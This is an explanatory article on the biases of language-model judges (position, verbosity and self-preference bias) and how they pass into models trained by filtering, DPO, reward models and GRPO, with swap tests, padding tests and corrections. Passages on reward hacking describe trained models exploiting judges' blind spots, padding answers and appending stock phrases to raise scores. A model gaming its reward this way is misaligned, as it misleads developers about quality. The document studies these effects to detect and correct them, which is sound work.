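# Biases of language-model judges and their effect on the models trained on their judgments

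## How a model's judgment becomes a training signal

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. Developers use judges to evaluate models, where a wrong verdict misleads whoever reads the results. They also use judges' verdicts in training to change another model's weights, so a wrong verdict can affect everything that model writes afterwards. Researchers call the trained model the "policy" or the "student".

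Some of a judge's errors are systematic. Judges favor some answers for reasons other than quality, such as their position in the prompt, their length or their resemblance to the judge's own writing. How much of this bias reaches the trained model depends on the form of the verdict and how the training step uses it.

### Pairwise and pointwise judging

In pairwise judging the prompt contains one question and two answers, and the judge chooses the better answer. An invented example:

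> Question: Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?
>
> Answer A: Cold makes the starch in bread recrystallise sooner, which hardens the crumb.
>
> Answer B: Bread is a complex food, and many factors affect how well it keeps. One of them is temperature. In the cold, the starch in bread recrystallises sooner, and this hardens the crumb.
>
> Which answer is better? Reply with A or B only.

The output is a single letter. In pointwise judging the judge sees one answer alone:

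> Question: Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?
>
> Answer: Cold makes the starch in bread recrystallise sooner, which hardens the crumb.
>
> Rate the answer from 1 to 10 for correctness and usefulness. Reply with the number only.

Here the output might be 8. Prompts used in practice are longer and often split quality into a list of criteria, called a rubric. The pointwise prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, contains a question, an answer and a single criterion, with instructions to grade only how well the answer meets that criterion and not to give generic background discussion a high score. The second instruction guards against padding like that in answer B.

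*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares pairwise judging with scoring each answer on its own. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, so pairwise judging can require many more judgments. Single scores require fewer, but they can miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the developer changes the judge model. The paper also describes a variant that gives the judge a reference solution to grade against. The format matters to an auditor because a judge that is shown one answer at a time can't favour an answer for appearing first or second.

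Much training needs no judge because a program can run code against tests or check a sum. But no such program can tell whether a letter of condolence is tactful, and human graders are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. In *Autorubric* (2026), judge calls for 50 training steps of a 4-billion-parameter model cost only about $12, or about a tenth of a cent for each of the roughly 12,800 answers graded.

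### Four routes into training

The simplest use of a judge is as a filter. A developer samples many answers, has the judge grade them, and puts those above a threshold into a data set for supervised fine-tuning, the training step in which a model learns to imitate given text. The data set includes the prompts and selected answers but not the grades, so fine-tuning makes every selected answer more probable regardless of its grade, and the model doesn't train on the rejected answers. If the judge passes long answers more readily, the selected answers will be longer on average than the full sample, and the trained model will learn to write longer answers. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used a judge to check simulated sessions of tool use against a rubric for each task and kept only the sessions that met the criteria.

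Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on rejected answers as well as chosen ones. Each record in its preference data contains a prompt, the answer labelled better and the rejected answer. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before training. DPO uses no separate reward model. In its standard form, it also ignores how strongly the judge preferred the chosen answer, so a near tie counts as much as a clear win. Features that the chosen answers share and the rejected ones lack become more probable, even if they have nothing to do with quality.

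DPO needs pairs of answers, which a developer can get from a pointwise judge by having it score several answers to a prompt and pairing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a pointwise rubric judge provided the signal for training the same 7-billion-parameter model by DPO and by GRPO (described below). An auditor therefore cannot tell from the judge's format alone which training method used its verdicts.

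The third route puts another model in between. A reward model is a model fitted to preference data that outputs a single score for an answer. Unlike a judge, it follows no written instructions. Fitting adjusts its scores until the gap between two answers' scores predicts which of them the label favours. Reinforcement learning comes next: the trained model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process can carry the trained model a long way from sensible text, so developers add a KL penalty, a term that holds the trained model near its starting point. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the standard objective as

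$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the trained model and π_ref the model it started from. D_KL measures how much the two models' probabilities for the same answers differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The smaller β is, the further the trained model can move from π_ref to raise its score. On this route, the judge's labels affect the trained model indirectly, through a reward model that generalises from them. If the labels favour long answers, the reward model will also favour long answers among those the judge never saw.

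Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can work without the stored pairs or the reward model. For each prompt, the trained model writes a group of answers and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean from each score (many versions also divide by the spread). Scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 become +2, 0, 0 and −2, so the update makes the first answer more probable and the last one less probable. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a frozen judge grades each answer against weighted criteria, using a source passage that the trained model never sees, and GRPO updates the model from these scores. The method doesn't require the scores to be kept afterwards, so an auditor may find no record of them unless the developer logged them.

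In GRPO, a judge's bias affects training only if it changes how answers to the same prompt score relative to one another. If the judge adds one point to every answer in the group, the subtraction removes it. GRPO also has its own effect on length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that the algorithm spreads an answer's credit or blame evenly over its tokens (the word fragments a model writes in), so a short good answer gets more credit per token than a long one, and a long bad answer gets less blame per token than a short one. This encourages long bad answers, so longer answers after a GRPO run don't prove that the judge is biased.

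### Judges in published training pipelines

The use of a model's verdicts in place of human preference labels goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels on harm. Such labels take time to collect and have to be collected again if the objective changes, whereas a developer who uses a model as the judge can rewrite its instructions. For each comparison, the judge was given a conversation, two answers and one of 16 written principles, and was asked which answer fitted the principle better. Bai and colleagues kept the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, such as 0.7 and 0.3, as a "soft" label. They collected 182,831 of these comparisons, added 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined data and used that model to train the assistant. Crowdworkers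 rated the assistant at least as highly as models trained with human labels on harm.

Storing the judge's verdicts as probabilities (soft labels) worked much better than storing them as 0 or 1 (hard labels). When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the trained model learned to write more extreme answers. This limit did not change which answer won each pair, so an audit that looks only at the winners would miss it.

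Bai and colleagues also found that when training against such a signal went on too long, the model became overly harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts, or closed with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without raising the quality the score was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring real quality to fall as the score rises. They add that AI labels have a particular weakness, because the training target is one model's approximation of human values. The target inherits that model's blind spots, and the trained model can learn to exploit them.

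By 2025 some developers were using the model being trained as its own judge. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 compared its own answers in pairs against a set of rubrics, and the resulting ranking served as the reward. Moonshot kept updating K2's judging ability during training with results from tasks that have checkable answers. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* warns that the method may favour answers that sound confident and assertive, even where the question is ambiguous, and that the model may then overstate its certainty. Moonshot explains why this might happen but does not measure it. The rubrics forbid hedges such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single direct answer. The cause is therefore in the written instructions, and a different judge model using the same rubrics could well have the same bias.

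In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model in training grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its grading as well. By DeepSeek's own assessment, this gives highly robust scores from only a small set of human annotations. Because the judge changes during training, an auditor's bias test from before the run no longer describes the judge at the end.

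*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes training a model with CISPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, using a judge's scores as the reward. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1. The developer, MiniMax, found that its judges preferred longer outputs over shorter ones that may have been better, whatever the quality of the reasoning. It tried more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the judge's architecture. These fixes often failed during reinforcement learning, even after MiniMax had checked them outside training. MiniMax then monitored answer length during training and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without any gain in task success.

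### Bias and random error

A judge's random errors usually do little lasting harm because they average out over many labels, but a bias consistently pushes training in one direction. Suppose a judge sees 10,000 pairs of equally good answers and picks at random. It will pick the longer answer about 5,000 times, give or take 50, and the trained model will learn almost nothing about length. If the judge instead picks the longer answer 60% of the time, it will do so about 6,000 times, an excess of 1,000. With a million pairs, the excess grows to 100,000, while chance accounts for swings of only about 500. More data therefore makes the biased signal clearer. Random errors still obscure real differences in quality, so the developer needs more labels to detect those differences.

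Repeated judging helps with the random part of a judge's error. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), voting over six judgments raised the model's average on RewardBench, a test of how well judges pick the better answer, from 87.0 to 89.6. But voting can't remove the biases that all six judgments share because they come from the same model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models grade each criterion, and the developers use the median grade as training data for their own judge. Taking the median filters out the quirks of a single model, but not those shared by most of the panel.

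Whether a judge's leaning acts as bias or as noise sometimes depends on the pipeline. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first and the developer always puts the stronger model's answer first, that model gets undeserved wins in every batch. Shuffling the order makes the same leaning help good and bad answers equally often, so it becomes random error. Zheng and colleagues suggest random placement for this reason, as a remedy that works at large scale.

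That leaning is called position bias, which means favouring an answer because of where it appears in the judge's prompt. Verbosity bias is favouring a longer answer more than its content merits. A judge that picks answer B in the bread example shows this bias, because B has more words but no more information. Self-preference, which Zheng and colleagues call self-enhancement bias, is a judge rating its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Family favouritism is the same error toward answers from related models, meaning models from the same developer's line or models that learned from the judge's outputs. These last two biases matter most when answers from several models compete. In GRPO, the trained model writes every answer in the group, so a flat bonus for authorship cancels out, but a bonus that grows with similarity to the judge's own style still affects training.

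A trained model reproduces a judge's bias when its answers shift toward what the judge favours. It amplifies the bias when that shift exceeds the judge's own rate of preference, or when the shift grows over rounds of training. The judge in the earlier example picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. To measure its effect, an auditor gives the same prompts to the model before and after training and counts how often the newer answer is longer. If the bias has no effect, the rate stays near 50%. A rate of 56% means the model has reproduced the bias, while 75% means it has amplified it. A rise from 56% to 59% after a second round with the same judge is also amplification, even though both figures are below 60%. A judge with a 60% preference can produce a 75% rate because the effects of successive updates add up, and the total shift depends on the number of updates and on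 β.

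## Testing a judge for position bias

A judge without position bias picks the same answer whether it appears first or second in the prompt. The swap test checks this by showing the judge every pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. It needs no human labels because it only compares the judge's two choices with each other.

### Running the swap test

1. Draw several hundred pairs from the data the judge will label in training, since results from another task may not carry over.
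2. Have the judge compare each pair with answer A first, then again with answer B first. Leave the rest of the prompt and the sampling settings alone.
3. Translate each verdict from a slot into an answer. "First" means A in the original order and B in the reversed order.
4. Count the pairs in which the same answer won both times. Their share of all pairs is the consistency rate.
5. Split the inconsistent pairs into those where the first slot won twice and those where the second slot won twice. Count separately any pair with a tie in only one order, and any unreadable output.

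The last step separates bias from random error. Suppose a judge is inconsistent on 300 of 1,000 pairs. If it chose the first slot both times on 150 of them and the second slot both times on the other 150, it favors neither slot. A split of 250 to 50 shows a strong bias toward the first slot, because chance alone would give about 150 each, with a standard deviation of about 9. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls the rate of consistent verdicts position consistency and the balance between the slots preference fairness.

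Repeating a question cannot replace swapping the order of the answers, because a judge that always picks the second slot will give the same verdict every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured 16 judges for both self-agreement on repeated runs and position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement (0.992) and was also among the most position-biased.

### Published results

Zheng and colleagues ran a swap test in 2023 on deliberately difficult pairs of answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in their MT-bench set twice, which produced answers so alike that people sometimes couldn't tell them apart. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. All three favoured the first position more often than the second. GPT-4 favoured the first on 30.0% of pairs and the second on 5.0%, while Claude-v1 favoured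 the first on 75.0% and the second on none.

Part of Claude-v1's position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, its consistency across swaps rose to 56.2% and the remaining bias reversed direction. Swapping the answers alone can't reveal this preference, because whichever answer comes first is still labelled "Assistant A", so an auditor needs another run with different labels.

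More recent judges still often fail the test. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Randomness alone can't explain the last figure, because a judge with no position bias, making two independent choices, would contradict itself on at most half the pairs if it had to pick a winner, or two-thirds if it could also declare a tie.

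In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the random variation between runs. The table shows how many pairs each judge decided differently when the order of the summaries changed. The last column shows the bias that their statistical model estimated, where negative values mean a preference for the summary shown second.

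| Judge | Changed verdicts | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other changes | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −2.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.11 |

In the study's main data set of 1,000 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second slot in 87% of the verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped. If two answers are equally good and the judge declares no tie, the study's statistical model predicts that the second wins about 99% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, 76% with GPT-4o-mini and 55% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

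Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively free of position bias because the plausible range for its estimate includes zero. But the raw counts split 68 to 38, and a judge with no position bias would produce a split that uneven only about once in 200 tests. Still, the difference is only 30 pairs, about 3% of the data set.

The same model can favor the first answer in one study and the second in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, although it leaned toward the second on SummEval. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first on 17 of 29, too close to even to show a lean in so small a sample. A published figure for a judge therefore can't replace a test with the developer's own prompt and data. Most of the newer judges here are small or inexpensive models, so these results are weak evidence about the largest current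 ones.

### Why close pairs are affected most

*Judging the Judges* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the main systematic study of position bias. According to *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), it found that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), it also found that the gap in quality between the answers had a significant effect, while the difference in length did not.

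A simple model shows why the quality gap matters. Let d be the strength of the judge's preference for answer A on content alone, and γ the strength of its pull toward the second slot. Then

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \begin{cases} \sigma(d+\gamma) & \text{if A is second} \\ \sigma(d-\gamma) & \text{if A is first} \end{cases}$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. Take d = 0.2, a slight preference for A. Without position bias, A would win 55% of the time. With γ = 0.4, it wins 65% of the time in the second slot and only 45% in the first, so the order decides which answer is the favourite. The average over both orders is 54.8%, close to the unbiased figure.

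If A is much better, with d = 3, the same γ moves its chance of winning only between 93% and 97%. At temperature 0 the judge gives the more probable verdict, so swapping the order changes the winner only if d lies between −γ and γ. For γ = 0.4, those are the pairs on which an unbiased judge would give A a 40% to 60% chance. The estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 corresponds to γ = 4.7, which widens that range to 1–99% and covers nearly every pair.

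### What position bias does to training

The training data contain prompts and answers, but not the order in which the judge read the answers. Position bias can therefore push training in a consistent direction only if an answer's position is correlated with some property of the answer.

A fixed order creates that link. If a new model's answers always come second and are as good as an older model's, a judge with γ = 0.4 picks them 60% of the time. DPO on these judgments would then make the new model's habits more probable, whatever they are, and so would a pairwise reward in GRPO. The link can also be accidental, for example if a script sorts answers by length before building the prompt. An auditor with the judge's logs can check how often each model's answers appeared second and how often the longer answer did.

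Randomising the order breaks the link and turns most of the bias into noise. In the example with d = 0.2 and γ = 0.4, the better answer still wins 54.8% of the time, so the developer loses almost no information. With γ = 4.7, it wins only 50.2% of the time. The number of labels needed to detect a preference grows with the inverse square of its distance from 50%, so this judge would need more than 700 times as many labels as an unbiased one. Its labels are therefore nearly useless on close pairs, even though randomising keeps it from rewarding the wrong model.

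### Correcting the verdicts

**Averaging both orders** means showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging its outputs, which doubles the number of judge calls. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) cites *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues' early study of training on AI feedback, for this method.

A developer who runs the judge in both orders can either combine the two verdicts or average the judge's probabilities and then take a verdict. When Wang, Zhang and Choi tested Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, combining verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7% and averaging probabilities gave 73.1%. In the example above, the verdicts would cancel out, with one win each for A and B, but the averaged probability of 54.8% still favours A. Inconsistent pairs therefore contain usable information about quality. Averaging requires access to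 the judge's probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that having the judge reason step by step first pushes the probabilities toward the extremes and makes severe position bias more common. Yet with averaged probabilities and a prompt that allowed no ties, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2%, while GPT-4o did better there without it.

Averaging probabilities also shrinks the preference when the bias is strong, as the 50.2% figure shows. Averaging log-odds, the numbers inside σ, avoids this. In the example, the log-odds are 0.6 and −0.2, and their mean is 0.2, which equals d. Zhang and colleagues prove that averaging the log-odds from both orders recovers the content preference if the bias acts as a single constant. When a judge returns only verdicts, their method must estimate that constant from many swapped pairs.

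**Discarding inconsistent pairs** also takes two calls per pair, and it loses data. On Zheng and colleagues' difficult pairs, it would have removed 35% of GPT-4's comparisons and 76% of Claude-v1's. It mainly removes close pairs, so the trained model learns little about small differences in quality. Zheng and colleagues kept inconsistent pairs as ties in their own evaluation, but standard DPO cannot use ties. The remaining labels can still contain other biases, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would be 100% consistent.

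Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three example judgments to the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but the longer prompt made each call four times as expensive. They warned that greater consistency might not mean greater accuracy and that the examples could introduce new biases.

**Statistical correction** estimates the position effect and removes it. DIAL gives every candidate model a score and every judge a constant preference for one slot, then fits both to all the verdicts at once. Cai and colleagues tested it with five order-sensitive judges on three sets of human preferences. They swapped the order of the answers in only 5% of comparisons, then added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. DIAL's agreement with human preferences stayed stable, while that of a method that ignored order fell.

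The method needs a lot of data. DIAL ranked between 5 and 20 models, each of which appeared in many comparisons, and the full study collected more than 410,000 judgments. Training pairs usually contain new answers that the judge compares only once, which doesn't provide the repeated comparisons needed to score each answer. A developer could instead estimate the judge's position effect on a few hundred swapped pairs and subtract it from the log-odds of later verdicts. Each later verdict would then need only one call, but this correction assumes that the effect is the same on every task, and Shi and colleagues found that it varies.

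This kind of correction cannot work if the new model's answer always came second, because the verdicts would look the same whether the new model was better or the judge preferred whichever answer came second. The developer has to swap the order of at least some pairs while collecting the data.

If a judge has a small position bias, randomizing the order of each pair is enough and requires no extra calls. If close pairs matter and the judge's probabilities are available, averaging them over both orders is worth the second call. If a judge depends on order as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on SummEval, the developer needs a different prompt or a different judge.

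### The order of options in a scoring rubric

Pointwise judging removes the order of the answers, but the order of the scores in a rubric can also bias a judge. Xu and colleagues point out that a judge choosing from a list of described scores is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. They gave six open-weight judges the same five score descriptions in ten different orders, arranged so that each score appeared equally often in each place. A judge with no position bias would choose each place 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B's choices were spread nearly evenly.

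The order of criteria also matters when one prompt asks for several scores. Moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale, with the largest change for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval.

These shifts can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, once by scores from the usual rubric order and once by scores averaged over ten orders. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the data set. GPT-OSS-120B had the weakest overall lean, but its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. So a judge can show little bias on average even when the rubric's order affects individual answers differently. Xu and colleagues did not train a model on these scores, so the effect on training remains unmeasured.

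Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Worked examples of a very low and a very high score reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over several rubric orders brought scores closer to human ratings than either method did, though mainly for strongly biased judges. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten did, and five gave 87%, while ten repeats of the same order gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

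In GRPO, a developer should use the same set of rubric orders for every answer in a group. Any shift in score that affects all the answers equally then disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. If each answer got its own random order, the shift would vary between answers and add noise to the comparison.

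## Testing a judge for verbosity bias

Judges usually score longer answers higher, but that alone doesn't show verbosity bias, because longer answers are often better. An answer that explains three causes of a fault needs more words than an answer that explains one, and may deserve the higher score.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of judges that grade medical answers, shows how hard it is to tell a justified preference for longer answers from a bias. On one set of questions, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better and scored 0.59 points higher on a rubric. The analysis compared the same judge's assessments of different answers to the same question, and controlled for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position in the prompt, but the judges could still have been rewarding extra medical information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*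 (2024) divides an answer's quality into desirability, which includes trustworthiness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which depends on length. A judge that rewards information will favour longer answers on average even if it gives no credit for padding.

Human verdicts are just as ambiguous. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. When the researchers reversed the lengths, people's preference for the better answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The paper doesn't attribute the whole fall to length bias, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and rewriting answers to a word count may change their quality. Three kinds of test separate length from quality more clearly.

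### Padding an answer without adding content

The most direct test lengthens an answer without changing its content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made each point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers and GPT-4 on 8.7%. All three correctly declared a tie between identical answers, so the failures weren't just an inability to recognise equal content.

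GPT-4's figure comes from two failures in 23 cases, which is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 28%. Repeating a whole list is also a crude form of padding, so a judge might notice it and still reward the introductions, restatements and general remarks that make real answers long.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues), tested newer judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. If a judge declares few ties, chance alone moves a score based on 50 pairs by about 0.14 in either direction, so the results for GPT-4o and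 Claude Sonnet 4 could both come from unbiased judges, although Soumik interprets Claude Sonnet 4's score as a preference for concise answers. With 400 pairs, chance would move the score by only about 0.05.

Soumik also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. An auditor needs this control because a judge that always chose the shorter answer would otherwise look resistant to padding.

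The padded and unpadded versions should have the same formatting. If the padded version also gains headings or bullet points, the result mixes verbosity bias with formatting bias. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred an answer with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold text) to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. For a pointwise judge, the auditor has the judge score each version separately and averages the differences.

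### Comparing the judge with people

Padding tests use artificial answers. Testing a judge on real answers requires an independent measure of quality, and *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) used human choices. Saito and colleagues first had GPT-4 compare answers that one model had written to three creative-writing prompts, and GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer when the difference in length was large enough. They didn't count this as proof of bias, since the longer answers might have been better. They then ran GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on conversations from HH-RLHF, a data set in which people had already chosen the more helpful of two assistants. Both judges agreed with people much more often when people had chosen the longer answer.

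Their metric is the difference between two error rates, where an error is any disagreement with the human choice:

$$V = P(\text{error} \mid \text{humans chose the shorter}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{humans chose the longer})$$

Suppose people chose the longer answer in 120 pairs and the shorter in 80, and the judge disagreed with them on 12 of the 120 and 32 of the 80. The error rates are 10% and 40%, and V is the second minus the first, or 0.30. V ranges from −1 for a judge that always picks the shorter answer to 1 for a judge that always picks the longer. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

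Mistakes in the human labels can inflate V. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and 20% of the human labels are wrong regardless of length. A perfect judge would then disagree with people on 37% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and on 10% of the rest, which gives V = 0.27. Some of GPT-4's 0.328 may therefore come from annotators' mistakes. If three people labelled each pair independently and the auditor kept only the unanimous labels, the perfect judge's V would fall to 0.03.

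V also treats a difference of five words the same as a difference of 500. Saito and colleagues recommend plotting the judge's agreement with people against the difference in length, because opposite errors at different lengths can cancel out. V measures bias only relative to people, so if the annotators reward padding, a judge that copies them scores zero and still passes their preference on to the trained model.

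The human baseline matters because people often favour longer answers too. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test on spoken dialogues, the length preference was 17.3 points for model judges and 12.9 for people, so only the 4.4-point difference would count as bias by this standard. The baseline also varies by language. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, people chose longer answers most often in Hindi, 85.6% of the time when judging relevance. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did and Llama-3.3-70B 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them about 2 points less.

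*Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges for verbosity bias on MT-Bench questions and found almost none in any of them. GPT-4o-mini had the highest score, only 0.010. The paper used one rubric and one way of measuring length differences, and it warns against generalising to others.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared how language-model judges and people chose between answers to scientific questions. Its regression separated the effect of length from the effects of citations and of content that only one of the answers contained. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its length advantage grew by one standard deviation.

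| Judge | SciArena (12,249 pairs) | ResearchQA (169 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| People | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 | +5.9 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.0 (not significant) | +2.0 (not significant) |

On SciArena, the three general-purpose judges favored longer answers, unlike the researchers who voted. On ResearchQA, the same judges favored length less than people did, so an auditor who used only that data set might conclude that they undervalue long answers. The ResearchQA result is weaker evidence because the sample is small and every pair came from the same two models, so a preference for the wordier model could look like a preference for length. Skywork-Critic, which was trained specifically to judge answers, showed no clear length preference on either data set.

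Hou and colleagues also told the judges not to let length influence them. At least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same, so a judge given this instruction still needs to be tested. They stress that their results are correlations, and a judge may be responding to some other feature that long answers share.

### Comparing correct and incorrect answers

The third kind of test uses questions with known answers, which avoids the problem of mistaken human labels. The auditor pairs a long correct answer with a short wrong one, and a short correct answer with a long wrong one. A judge without verbosity bias should be right equally often on both kinds of pair. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) uses this design and includes a harder version, in which the correct answer is just a final result and the wrong one is a long,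 persuasive chain of reasoning.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. This equals V, with the known answer in place of the human choice. Some judges fail such tests. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

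Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a partial version of the test on five reward models. They had Llama-3.1-8B solve each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, up to 100 times to obtain one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. Each reward model scored the incorrect answer against each correct version. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the correct answer scored higher, before and after a correction described below.

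| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than chance when the answers were about equally long. It chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was verbose, because it preferred longer answers. The four newer models tended to prefer shorter ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B, for example, chose the correct answer 84.9% of the time when it was concise and 71.0% when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to remove the preference for long answers.

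None of the wrong answers were long, so the experiment didn't measure how often DeBERTa would choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one, though it would probably do so in many cases. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes into some verbose answers, which would lower their scores for reasons other than length.

A raw correlation between length and score can be misleading. On RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B tended to give longer answers higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.267). Yet it was less likely to choose a correct maths answer after the answer became longer.

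### Removing the length direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from inside the reward models. Before it outputs a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, its internal activation h. The researchers averaged the activations for verbose correct answers, did the same for concise correct answers, and took the difference. This gave them a direction p, scaled to length 1, along which the model represents verbosity. They then subtracted the part of each activation that lay along p:

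$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The model computes its score from what remains. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, accuracy on verbose answers rose from 71.0% to 81.4%, while accuracy on concise answers barely changed. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

The correction narrowed the gap between verbose and concise answers from 34.2 points to 0.8, as intended, but DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones on these problems, and its preference for longer answers had hidden this. A correction can therefore remove a bias without making a judge usable, and a fall in accuracy afterwards doesn't prove that the correction failed.

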